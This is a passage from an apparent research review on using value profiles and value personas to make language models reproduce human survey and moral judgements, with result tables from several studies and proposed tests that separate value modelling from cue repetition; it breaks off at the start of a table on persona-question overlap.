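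A group profile describes what members of a group, such as Protestants or people with low incomes, tend to value. Like a demographic persona, it gives every member the same description, so it can't help predict how members differ from one another.

### How much an inferred profile reveals

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much an inferred profile reveals about a person's other judgements. They used two models. The first, the encoder, reads some of a person's ratings and writes a bulleted list of values and beliefs that the person may hold. Its instructions ask for general beliefs that could apply to other situations. The second, the decoder, reads this list and a new case, and gives a probability to each possible rating. The researchers compared these probabilities with ratings by the same person that the encoder had not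 seen:

> loss = average of −ln(probability given to the rating the person chose)
>
> usable information = loss without a description − loss with the description

Scores are measured in nats. If the decoder gives Teresa's actual answer a probability of 0.50 without a description and 0.56 with one, the description scores ln(0.56 / 0.50), or 0.11 nats. A description that lowers the probability of the actual answer gets a negative score.

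Sorensen and colleagues compared value profiles with demographic facts and with the person's earlier ratings, copied into the prompt as examples. They trained a separate copy of Gemma 2 (2024, 9 billion parameters) as the decoder for each kind of description, and another copy with no description. Each copy learned from half of the people in a dataset and predicted the ratings of the other half. The encoder needed no training, and the best profiles came from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives the usable information, in nats, for each of the six datasets.

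| What people judged | Demographics | Value profile | Earlier ratings | Share kept by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political and social questions (OpinionQA) | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| Toxicity in chatbot conversations (DICES) | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| Whether an action is moral (ValuePrism) | none available | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |
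| British political opinions (Habermas) | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 52% |
| Which of two chatbot replies is better (PRISM) | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 | not meaningful |

The last two datasets have fewer than 10,000 ratings each, so their figures are noisy. In the four larger ones, earlier ratings were the most informative, and the profile kept more than 70 per cent of their information. Demographics added almost nothing on hate speech and toxicity. On hate speech, the decoder was right 70.5 per cent of the time with no description, 70.7 per cent with demographics, 74.8 per cent with a profile and 76.3 per cent with up to 32 earlier ratings. The high figures for ValuePrism should be read differently because its "raters" are values that GPT-4 wrote and applied, not people.

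OpinionQA is the exception, where demographics did slightly better than the value profile. But the demographic description included the person's political ideology, which supplied 0.091 nats on its own, and party, which supplied 0.069. Sex, race, education, income, region and marital status supplied no more than 0.004 each, so the description was largely a brief statement of political values. The demographics and the value profile each added information the other lacked, and together they supplied 0.158 nats, as much as 32 of the person's earlier answers.

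The percentages understate how much information a profile loses. People in the OpinionQA data answered about 73 questions each, and the encoder wrote each profile from about 37 of those answers on average. The profile helped prediction only as much as copying eight answers into the prompt. The quality of the encoder also matters. On toxicity, predictions were worse with profiles written by two smaller Gemma 2 models than with no description.

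A few ready-made profiles could sometimes replace the individual ones. Sorensen and colleagues took 100 profiles, picked the eight that together best fitted the people in the training half, and assigned each new person to whichever of the eight best predicted their earlier ratings. This supplied 0.121 nats on OpinionQA and 0.098 on toxicity, more than individual profiles did. On toxicity, even two profiles supplied 0.064, one describing high tolerance for offensive language and the other a strong reaction to it. Much of what the profiles captured there may therefore be a general tendency to rate harshly or leniently, which helps predict ratings but gives little information about how someone weighs one value against another. Eight profiles were not enough for hate speech (0.036) or ValuePrism (0.071), where people or values differ in more ways.

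The decoder seems to respond to what a profile means. For an item about choosing not to get a vaccine, it gave "moral" a probability of 92 per cent with a profile that stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" 94 per cent with one that stressed the collective good. Sorensen and colleagues showed Gemini many such pairs and asked it to match the profiles to the predictions. It was right 80 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. They had chosen the pairs with the largest differences, so the test is weak evidence of how the decoder handles finer distinctions.

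These results measure how much information a description holds for a model trained to use it, not the effect of prompting alone. Each decoder had learned from other people's ratings how such descriptions relate to answers in that dataset, and an ordinary prompted model gets no such training. When Sorensen and colleagues tried decoders without this training, the predictions were less accurate and the probabilities less reliable.

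### Value personas as a national sample

Abels and colleagues tested value personas with prompting alone. They built the personas from the ten survey items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. A model wrote one sentence, beginning with "You", for every possible answer, so a respondent's ten answers become ten sentences. For each of 35 other questions, including the one about divorce, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each option. They averaged these probabilities over many respondents from the same country to predict the national answer.

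The study covered the United Kingdom and nine places at the edges of the map, where values are most distinctive: Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan. It compared the value personas with generic, country and demographic prompts on twelve models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families. It measured error as the gap between the predicted and real national means, as a share of the scale.

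Value personas came closest to the real means for most combinations of model and country. The other prompts did fairly well for the United Kingdom but much worse for countries such as Ghana, where value personas helped most. The pattern was similar for national forecasts. Value personas also beat country prompts on most of the questions.

Abels and colleagues then changed one feature of the personas at a time. Replacing the value sentences with facts such as age, gender and education raised the error. This is the most direct comparison between the two kinds of persona, because both describe individual members of the population and differ only in content. Adding the person's nationality improved results a lot for the demographic personas but only modestly for the value personas, so the value sentences already gave the model much of the information it would otherwise infer from the country's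 name.

Giving the ten answers as raw questions and answers, instead of as sentences, also worked much worse. In contrast, Sorensen and colleagues found that raw ratings worked better than written profiles, but they had trained a decoder to use the ratings. An untrained model may need the answers spelled out as values before it applies them to a new subject. Sorensen and colleagues' profiles also had to summarise many ratings, whereas the ten sentences leave out little of the ten answers.

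By default, the model that wrote the sentences implied more than the respondent had said. For example, someone who opposes homosexuality might come across as conservative about everything. Accuracy improved when the researchers told the model to guard against such inferences. Using GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the sentences made no significant difference.

Shapley values measure how much each of the ten items changes the error, on average, when it is added to different combinations of the others. By this measure, every item reduced the error on average across countries, but some increased it in particular places. An index of postmaterialism, which records whether people put freedom and participation ahead of order and economic stability, reduced the error considerably for Japan and Sweden but increased it for Colombia and Puerto Rico. A model may have learned what usually goes with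 postmaterialist values in rich countries and apply it where the link is weaker.

The result is less decisive than it looks, partly because some of the ten items are close in meaning to the test questions, as with homosexuality and divorce. The personas also use real answers from each country, which the comparison prompts lack. A fairer comparison would be a simple regression that predicts the test answers from the same ten answers, fitted on data from other countries where people have answered both sets of questions. Abels and colleagues also point out that researchers have written a great deal about the Inglehart–Welzel map, so models may reproduce its associations more easily than those of a less studied scheme.

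### Widening the spread without moving the mean

The value personas produced more varied answers than country prompts did, but still far less variety than real people show. A common remedy is to raise the temperature, T, which flattens the model's probabilities. On an ordered scale this also tends to pull the mean towards the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore add a second factor that pulls the mean back:

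> new probability of option k ∝ p(k)^(1/T) × exp(β × r(k))

Here p(k) is the model's original probability for option k, r(k) is the option's position on the scale, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. Setting T above 1 flattens the probabilities. The researcher then solves for the β that restores the original mean.

Suppose a model with Teresa's persona answers a question with four options as in the first row of this table:

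| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 9% | 81% | 9% | 2.98 | 0.22 |
| T = 2 only | 6% | 19% | 56% | 19% | 2.88 | 0.61 |
| T = 2 and β = 0.18 | 4% | 16% | 57% | 23% | 2.98 | 0.56 |

Raising the temperature alone nearly triples the variance but lowers the mean by 0.1. Adding β keeps the mean the same, and the variance still rises almost as much. Abels and colleagues chose the temperature T for each question by fitting it to human answers on all the other questions. The corrected answers were about as varied as the human ones. The error in the national means did not change, because the method holds those means fixed.

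The correction can't improve agreement with individuals. It doesn't change any persona's expected answer, so the expected answers of the simulated Teresa and the simulated Rui are no further apart than before. It adds variety by making each of them more likely to give an unusual answer, whereas much of the variety in a real population comes from stable differences between people.

Flattening doesn't always widen the spread either. If the original probabilities are 81, 9, 9 and 1 per cent, the same procedure with T = 2 lowers the variance from 0.45 to 0.41. The mean is so close to the low end of the scale that keeping it there requires moving probability towards the low options. This could matter for questions such as whether bribery can be justified, which most people answer at or near "never".

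### Profiles for groups

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, estimated value profiles for 22 demographic attributes in OpinionQA, using 5 per cent of the data. They first scored how strongly each answer option supports or opposes a value, from −10 to 10, by having a model rank it against texts with known scores. They then combined these scores with the shares of the group that chose each option:

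> group's score on a question = relevance × Σ (share choosing the option × option's score for the value)

If 70 per cent of a group chose an option that scores 6 for tradition and 30 per cent chose one that scores −4, the weighted sum is 3. Relevance is how close a question's answers are in meaning to the value, so a question about traffic hardly affects the tradition score. Averaging over questions and rescaling gives the group's profile.

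Kim and colleagues used these profiles in prompts and asked three open-weight models for the group's most common answer to other questions. The comparison prompt only named the group. Accuracy rose from 56.6 to 59.1 per cent for Qwen3-32B, from 51.2 to 55.7 for Phi-4 and from 56.8 to 59.1 for GLM-4-32B. These averages hide large differences between kinds of group. The table shows the change in percentage points:

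| Groups defined by | Qwen3-32B | Phi-4 | GLM-4-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +3.5 | +9.7 | +11.5 |
| Religion | +2.2 | +12.9 | +1.1 |
| Sex | +3.1 | +1.7 | +7.2 |
| Income | +4.3 | −2.8 | +0.6 |
| Education | +2.5 | −1.3 | −2.6 |
| Region | +3.0 | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| Party | +1.3 | +2.8 | −0.9 |
| Ideology | +0.2 | +0.8 | −1.1 |

The profiles added little for party and ideology, probably because those labels already convey a group's values. This agrees with Sorensen and colleagues' OpinionQA exception. The three largest gains occurred where naming the group had worked unusually badly. Phi-4 was right only 42.8 per cent of the time when the prompt named a race. Part of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding whatever went wrong with those labels. Kim and colleagues did not report how often the general public's most common answer would have been right. That comparison would show whether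 the models had learned anything specific to the groups.

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) described groups by example answers to other questions, without naming any values. When the examples were the group's real majority answers, Llama-3.1-70B correctly predicted 81.0 per cent of party groups' answers in OpinionQA and 71.2 per cent of countries' answers in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. It was much less accurate on both datasets when the prompt only named the group.

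Mahbub and colleagues then had the model make up the example answers, using a search procedure that kept changing them until each was as predictable as possible from the others. The invented examples worked as well as the real ones, with accuracies of 81.9 and 71.7 per cent on the two datasets. When the researchers altered some of the invented answers so that the same number were correct but they were less predictable from one another, accuracy fell by about eight percentage points on both datasets.

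The invented answers contained no new data about Democrats or Jordanians, so they must have brought out associations the model already had. The explanations that GPT-4 invented for survey respondents had a similar effect. When a group profile works better than a bare label, then, only part of the gain may come from the survey data, and the rest from a fuller and more consistent prompt. The invented answers improved accuracy for Democrats, Republicans, Turkey and Jordan, but not significantly for Independents, Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy for Brazil fell.

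### The whole profile or only the relevant values

A person has a position on all 19 values, but most questions involve only a few of them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* tests whether it helps to name only those few. The setting is personalisation, with the model giving the person advice. A classifier first marks how relevant each value is to the request, and the researchers combine this with the person's questionnaire scores:

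> weight of a value = person's score × relevance (0, 0.5 or 1)

The prompt names the two values with the highest weights and up to two relevant values that the person ranks below average. Suppose Teresa asks whether to leave her town for a better-paid job in Lisbon. If she scores 1.2 for tradition, 0.7 for personal security and −0.8 for achievement, the prompt lists tradition and security as values that matter strongly to her and achievement as one that does not. It omits her views on animal welfare because they are not relevant to her question.

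The researchers collected questionnaire answers from 959 Americans and picked 152 profiles that were as different as possible. They wrote about 1,500 dilemmas in which two values conflict and kept part of them for testing. GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed each relevant value. The score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's own priorities:

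| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.131 | 0.096 | 0.064 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.214 |
| Selected values | 0.372 | 0.541 | 0.354 |

Stating age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation made practically no difference. Party is informative about political opinions, but these dilemmas were about personal matters such as family and work. Both prompts that stated values did much better, and selected values worked better than the full profile in all three models.

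When the researchers removed from Llama's prompt the values it was told to rank lower, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295 in a smaller run, about the same as with the full profile. So selecting values helped mainly by telling the model which relevant values to rank first and which last, and hiding the irrelevant ones helped little. The score covers only the values that the classifier marked as relevant, so a prompt with selected values nearly gives the model the ranking that the researchers score it against.

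Human readers noticed a much smaller effect. Fifty-one people rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly pieces of advice expressed particular values. The targeted values averaged 4.44 in ordinary advice and 4.62 in advice from the selected-values prompt. Ratings for other values did not change.

Some models may handle a long list of values badly because they don't weigh them as a person would. Kim and colleagues tested this with a version of the Value Anchor, a prompt that tells a model to answer as someone who considers a stated value important. They gave models five values at once, some to endorse and some to reject. The one value marked as strongly endorsed dominated the responses, while responses on the rejected values mostly moved only towards neutral. When the prompt described someone who rejects kindness to others, the responses of Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet hardly changed, while those of Grok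 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed a lot. The advice study also found the poorest agreement for people who put power, status and achievement first. A value persona may therefore represent people with unpopular priorities less well, even when it describes them accurately.

These correlations don't show that a persona predicts what Teresa would decide, and the researchers state that predicting users' choices was not their aim. Advice can reflect her values faithfully and still recommend staying in the town when she would have left.

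### How large the advantage is, and what data it needs

The evidence that value personas outperform demographic personas is strongest for national averages. Abels and colleagues found this advantage across many models and very different countries, though with one survey and one scheme of values. Value personas are typically a few points better than a label at predicting a group's most common answer, but this gain disappears when the label is political. They also help somewhat in reproducing the spread of answers, but need a correction fitted to human data.

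For individuals, the evidence is weaker. The clearest gain, about four percentage points of accuracy over demographics on hate speech and toxicity, comes from trained decoders. On OpinionQA, which is closer to moral and political judgement, a profile had no advantage over demographics that included politics. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* compared its personas with the same people's later answers in the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey. The personas came closer to the overall distribution of answers, especially in areas tied to stable attributes and values. But predictions for individuals remained limited, and they were worst for subjective questions on which people differ, which include many value judgements.

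Value personas also need more data than demographic ones. A researcher can build demographic personas from census tables, but the value personas in these studies required ten survey answers per person, a 57-item questionnaire, or dozens of earlier judgements of the same kind. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, tried to avoid this problem by building personas from public behavioural data. Personas from unrelated sources rarely did better than basic demographics, mainly because the people in the data did not match the population of interest. Results improved substantially when the researchers assigned the personas to the right groups. Personas built from answers to the target survey also predicted answers to new questions better when more earlier answers were available.

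Abels and colleagues found that the error stopped falling after a fairly small number of personas, so the method needs little computing. But collecting values data only to build personas would often make little sense, because a researcher who can ask a small sample of Ghanaians ten questions about their values can also ask them about divorce. Value personas are most useful when a values survey of the right people already exists and the new question comes up afterwards.

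## What it would take to show that a model is modelling values

Value modelling means working out how a person with the described values would judge a subject, even one the description doesn't mention. But a persona can also bring a model's answers closer to people's through several simpler processes.

Suppose a persona prompt describes Teresa, a 58-year-old in a small Portuguese town, as someone who cares a great deal about following traditions and customs. The model is asked how far she agrees with a European Social Survey statement that obedience and respect for authority are the most important values children should learn. It answers that she agrees. The model may have repeated a cue from the prompt, because "following customs" is close in meaning to "obedience". It may have relied on a stereotype about people of her age in such towns, or ignored the description and predicted the average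 answer. If Teresa and most other people do agree, all three processes give the right answer.

Now suppose the model is given the case of a widower of 80 who has fallen twice at home but wants to keep living alone. His daughter has a spare room. How hard should she press him to move in? The case never mentions tradition, custom or religion. Teresa thinks old people belong with their children, so she would tell the daughter to press hard. Her neighbour Rui, who is her age but puts personal freedom first, would leave the decision to the widower.

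| What the model does | Obedience in children | The widower |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a cue | Teresa agrees, because the wording is close | Its usual answer, because no wording matches |
| Recalls a stereotype about age and place | The same answer for Teresa and Rui | The same answer for Teresa and Rui |
| Predicts the average | The same answer for everyone | The same answer for everyone |
| Models values | Teresa agrees more than Rui | Teresa favours pressing him more than Rui does |

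Only the widower's case distinguishes modelling values from repeating cues. Value modelling is harder to distinguish from a stereotype about traditional people than from one about people of a certain age, because a stereotype about traditional people is already a belief about what follows from a value.

### From better agreement to value modelling

A researcher who wants to argue from better agreement to value modelling needs five premises:

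1. The persona raises agreement with human answers above that of a matched no-persona prompt.
2. The gain depends on what the persona says, not on its length or form.
3. The gain depends on matching the right persona to the right person.
4. The gain extends to items that are far in meaning from the persona.
5. The model weights the details of the persona roughly as they predict human answers.

Together, these premises make value modelling a good explanation of the gain by ruling out rival explanations, but they don't prove it. A model may be able to model values but not do so with a particular prompt. A failed premise is therefore usually stronger evidence that value modelling doesn't explain a result than that the model lacks the ability.

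If a matched prompt without a persona agrees with people equally well, the persona has produced no gain to explain. Taday Morocho and colleagues found roughly this with demographic personas. The model could still be modelling values, because one that correctly infers that Teresa is strict can lose accuracy by exaggerating how strict she is. A de-meaned R² of zero would be much harder to reconcile with value modelling.

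Length and form matter because any added text can change a model's answers. A researcher can test for this by keeping the persona's sentences but reversing their content, so that tradition becomes unimportant to Teresa. If agreement stays the same, the content had no effect and value modelling can't explain the gain. The same is true if an equally long persona about irrelevant matters produces the whole gain. If it produces only part of the gain, value modelling may still explain the rest. Reversal doesn't rule out cue repetition, because a model that merely repeats cues will also reverse its answer about obedience.

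In the Megastudy, shuffling the personas removed nearly all of the small effect, which suggests that the match between persona and person mattered. If Rui's persona predicted Teresa's answers as well as her own did, the match would not matter. That would be a serious problem for any claim about individuals, but researchers would first need to rule out the possibility that people's values predict their choices poorly. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 47 Americans a values questionnaire and over a hundred everyday dilemmas from Reddit, each with four actions that expressed different values. Questionnaire scores correlated at only 0.41 with how often people chose the matching actions, though this figure is rough because it rests on ten values. A model that applied Teresa's stated values perfectly might therefore often miss what she would choose, so it should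 be judged against how well stated values predict real people's choices.

This standard matters even more for items far from the persona in meaning. Researchers can measure that distance with embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent texts. If the gain disappears as the distance grows, cue repetition explains the results as well as value modelling does, unless the person's values also stop predicting human answers at that distance. Researchers can test for this with a regression fitted to people's answers.

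Some evidence suggests that models can apply a value to a case that doesn't name it. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues told four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose the action that best expressed a given value. The models chose correctly 88.7 per cent of the time on average, against 25 per cent by guessing. Accuracy fell slightly when they had to answer as a person who held the value, with Gemini's falling most, by 3.9 percentage points on average. But GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 had written the actions to express the values, so the wording may have made the match easy. The experiment also didn't test whether the models could predict a real person's choices.

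*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separated a value from a surface cue more strictly. It showed models between 5 and 40 choices in which a value and a superficial feature always went together. For example, a user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. It then swapped the superficial features, so the model had to predict whether this user would choose a harmless but informal assistant or a fair but formal one.

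Nine models, the newest from April 2025, followed the value in only 30 per cent of cases. Extra examples made no difference. An explicit instruction to follow the value raised the figure to 33 per cent, while reasoning step by step lowered it to 25 per cent. The models followed tradition most often, at 51 per cent, which is still close to chance. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models which values the options expressed, the models matched them accurately. The models therefore seem to have difficulty inferring a value from someone's choices, which a persona with stated values doesn't require them to do.

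These percentages don't measure error, because the user's past choices fit both readings equally well. The design is more useful than the score, because researchers could reuse it. They could describe earlier judgements in which Teresa always chose an option that was both customary and cheap, then have the model predict whether she would choose a customary, expensive funeral or a novel, cheap one. Answers from people like Teresa would show which reading was right.

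Suchecki and Florès found that models rely heavily on the persona detail closest in meaning to the question. For the obedience item, the persona accounted for about five times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. This could also be consistent with value modelling, because a model might reason from values badly, like someone who believes that all traditional people are authoritarian. But cue repetition would produce weights that follow similarity of meaning, so this failure favours that simpler explanation.

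### One named value and the other eighteen

People who care about tradition also tend to care more about conformity and security, and less about novelty. Schwartz arranged his 19 values in a circle on this basis, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. If a prompt names only one value and the model adjusts the others in the way they vary in people, it has gone beyond the literal description.

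*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six models that are now obsolete. Each model answered all 57 items of Schwartz's questionnaire in one session and repeated this 300 times for each type of prompt. The Value Anchor prompt told the model to answer as a person characterised by a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws". The phrases came from a different questionnaire, so they referred to the same values without repeating the items. Three other types of prompt gave demographic details and a hobby, a short persona the model had invented, or a title and surname, and a fourth gave no persona.

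For each set of 300 sessions, the researchers calculated the correlations between the 19 values and turned them into a flat map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. They then aligned it with a map based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups:

> misfit = Σ (distance between a value's position on the model's map and on the human map)²

The sum runs over the 19 values, and a perfect match scores 0. These are the results at a temperature of 0.7:

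| Model | No persona | Value Anchor | Demographic | Invented persona | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

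The Value Anchor prompt gave the best or joint best match for every model except Gemma 2 27B. Names such as "Ms. Garcia", which state no values, did almost as well with both Gemma models, so a prompt did not always have to name a value to bring out the human pattern.

Rozen and colleagues also looked at how the named value affected the rest. In nearly all the models, scores were highest for the named value, almost as high for its neighbours, and lowest on the opposite side of the circle. A cosine curve describes this shape well:

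> score of a value = average + b × cos(angle between that value and the named one)

This curve is enough to produce the human map. If the personas name values spaced evenly around the circle, and one ignores random variation, the formula implies that

> correlation between two values = cos(angle between them)

Neighbouring values, about 19 degrees apart, would then correlate at 0.95, and opposite values at nearly −1. The circular map and the curve are therefore the same finding, and it is a real one because the prompt contained nothing about the other 18 values.

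But correlations this strong would be unrealistic, and a map that mainly shows how values are arranged can look right even when the values are too strongly correlated. Suchecki and Florès measured how closely answers are connected by calculating the effective number of independent patterns in the answers to 15 attitude questions, which is 15 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they all move together. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites other work in which simulated respondents answered too consistently, and a study in which neither persona prompts nor extra training reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey.

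The main rival explanation of the Value Anchor result is the wording of the questionnaire. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* used only the text of the 57 items, with no persona or simulated respondent. The researchers computed an embedding for each item and subtracted the average embedding, which removes what all the items have in common. The resulting similarities between the 19 values explained 55 per cent of the variance in the similarities found in human data. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) shows that such patterns can mislead. When researchers used embeddings to score clinical interviews against questionnaire items, the relationships between the scores followed the items' wording more closely than they followed the patients' self-reports.

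A model could therefore produce much of the circle by comparing the named phrase with the wording of each item. A researcher could check this by predicting every change in the answers from similarity in wording alone, and testing whether the model's answers match people's better than those predictions do. This would be a strict test, since some of the similarity exists because the values themselves are related.

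### Choices that a persona should leave alone

If a model is modelling values, changing one value in a persona should not change its answers to unrelated choices. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested this by changing one trait and checking whether an unrelated choice changed too. For instance, they described a user who liked or disliked risk, then had the model choose between a bright orange phone case and a grey one. The persona either left colour out, gave a colour preference, or stated that the user had no consistent leaning.

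If the persona leaves colour out, a change may be reasonable, because people who like risk might also like bright colours. It is not reasonable if the persona rules out any leaning. The model doesn't have to choose each case half the time, but its choice shouldn't depend on the user's attitude to risk:

> unwanted shift = |P(orange, user likes risk) − P(orange, user dislikes risk)|

Ren and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters in 477 decision settings and counted every shift above 0.15. Such shifts occurred in at most 3.6 per cent of settings with a stated preference, but in 37.7 to 76.3 per cent, depending on the model, with a statement of no preference. A test that only checks whether a model follows stated preferences would have missed the shifts that followed a statement of no preference.

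The unwanted shifts can also distort an experiment's conclusions. In another test, models chose between a volatile and a stable investment fund for users who had no colour preference, and the prompt explained that the brochure colours were random. The measured effect of liking risk was 0.950 when the volatile fund had the vivid brochure and 0.695 when the researchers swapped the colours. The 25.5-point gap is an average over five models, two of which showed little or no distortion. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B had large gaps even though they correctly reported that the user had no colour preference at least 97 per cent of the time. A model's ability to restate a persona is therefore poor evidence that it applies the persona properly.

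Ren and colleagues traced most of the shift to when the model compares the options. Models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. When the researchers blocked attention from the options and the question to the risk description, the unwanted shifts fell by 72 to 88 per cent, but the persona's intended effect on risky decisions also fell, to 3 per cent of its normal size. The models apparently used the same route for relevant and irrelevant influences.

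This failure doesn't rule out value modelling, because a model may draw a sound conclusion about risk and an unfounded one about colour. The intended effects remained at full strength when the persona declared no colour preference. But the failure makes gains on distant items harder to interpret. If a persona affects all of a model's answers, its answers to distant items will change too, and some of the new answers will happen to match people's. A convincing test therefore needs control items on which traditional and untraditional people don't differ, where the persona should have no effect. Ren and colleagues studied attitudes to risk and time, not moral values, and judged the models against the prompt's instructions, not against human answers. Their figures don't show how often a tradition persona would affect unrelated answers.

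### From questionnaires to everyday replies

Most of this evidence comes from questions with fixed options. Teresa's values should also show in the advice she gives a friend, and a model that is modelling her values should be able to reflect them in the advice it writes as her.

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built material for such a test. They collected 104 real queries from chatbot users, a Reddit forum and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. About 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts and filled in a values questionnaire. The researchers linked a reply to a value if its ratings correlated sufficiently with the raters' scores for that value. The link therefore depends on who identifies with the reply rather than on which value it appears to express.

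*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* used these replies to check whether the effects of a persona carry over from questionnaires. Seven open-weight models took on eight demographic personas. For each persona, the researchers measured how the model's ten value scores changed, once from its questionnaire answers and once from the probabilities it gave to the replies linked to each value. They compared the direction of these changes with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey:

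> cosine similarity = Σ (model's change × people's difference) / (√Σ model's change² × √Σ people's difference²)

The sums run over the ten values. A result of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite direction.

| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | Everyday replies |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
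| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Below university level | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University level or above | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | −0.03 |

The averages hide differences between personas. In the everyday replies, the left-wing and female personas moved the models in roughly the right direction, while the right-wing and male personas moved them in roughly the wrong one. Real differences between such groups run in opposite directions, so both personas in a pair probably moved the replies the same way, which would be an effect of having any persona at all rather than of the group it described.

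The questionnaire makes the task easier because its items reveal what they measure. When models had to identify which values an item measured, they scored 0.69 out of 1 on the questionnaire and only 0.09 on the everyday replies. A model playing an 80-year-old can therefore easily answer an item about following customs with a stereotype, but in a reply about a family quarrel it would have to identify where custom matters. The results fit stereotype recall better than value modelling.

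These results don't settle the matter, because the personas named groups rather than values. The models may have failed to infer what men or right-wing people value, and might have done better with those values in the prompt. The measure also relies on the probability a model gives to replies written by GPT-4o. That probability depends on a reply's length and style as well as its content, and it can't show what the model would write freely. Participants' questionnaire answers, however, did predict which replies they would identify with, even in a part of the sample that the researchers had set aside. A fairer test of value modelling would be to repeat the experiment with value personas based on those participants' answers.

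### Whether a map of values is a value model

One could object that these tests demand too much. If a model has learned which values go together and uses those associations to fill in what a persona leaves out, it already has a model of human values. People may do much the same when they guess a neighbour's opinions.

The best support for this reply comes from models' internal activity. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared a model's internal activity when its responses expressed a value with its activity when they did not. The average difference gave a direction for each of Schwartz's ten values. Pushing the model's activity along one of these directions made it express that value more in questionnaires and other tests. The directions were related to one another much as the values are in Schwartz's circle. Directions taken from English text also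 worked in other languages, which surface word matching can't easily explain.

In the same experiments, values that a model expressed spontaneously and values that a prompt told it to express only partly shared a mechanism. The part specific to prompts strengthened obedience to instructions in general, even in tasks such as translation. Some of a value persona's effect may therefore come from this general obedience rather than from the values it describes.

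*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) questions how closely a model's map of values matches the human one. Its researchers steered a model towards one value, recorded which others changed, and used the results to predict which values would change with new roles and questions. Their predictions were better than those from a map that GPT-4o had drawn up from Schwartz's theory. The models' values were therefore connected in a stable way, but not quite as the theory describes. However, GPT-4o's reading of the theory is a weak substitute for human data.

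The reply is right that value modelling requires no extra inner ingredient. The definition concerns what a model can do with a description, and the model could do it using a learned map. A purely statistical method, such as a regression fitted to people's answers, could also satisfy all five premises, but the regression couldn't predict how people would judge the widower's case until enough people had judged it. If a language model reliably predicted how people with different values would judge new cases, its reliance on learned associations would be a poor reason to deny that it was modelling values.

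But knowing how values go together isn't enough to judge a case. To judge the widower's situation, the model must recognise that family custom and personal freedom are both at stake and weigh one against the other. The map can also mislead the model, because it describes typical people. In her fuller description, Teresa cares greatly about both custom and making her own decisions, which lie on opposite sides of the circle. A model that relied on the map and only her attachment to custom would predict that she cares little about personal freedom and would want the daughter to press hard. A model that used the whole description would give a more divided answer.

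People with unusual combinations of values therefore provide the clearest test, because typical associations and their stated values predict different judgements. A researcher could recruit people who score high on both tradition and self-direction, give a model their values, and compare its judgements of new dilemmas with theirs. The existing evidence is not encouraging. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, a single value dominated, as one would expect if models started from that value and filled in the rest.

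## When the persona comes close to stating the answer

A persona with the line "You believe that marriage is for life" leaves a model almost nothing to work out about divorce. The overlap between a persona and a question is usually less obvious than that, and it comes in degrees. Suppose the question is again how far divorce can be justified, and a researcher can add one line to Teresa's description:

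| Degree of overlap | Line added | What the model has to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Same item | Asked last month how far divorce can be justified, you chose 4 out of 10. | Copy a number |
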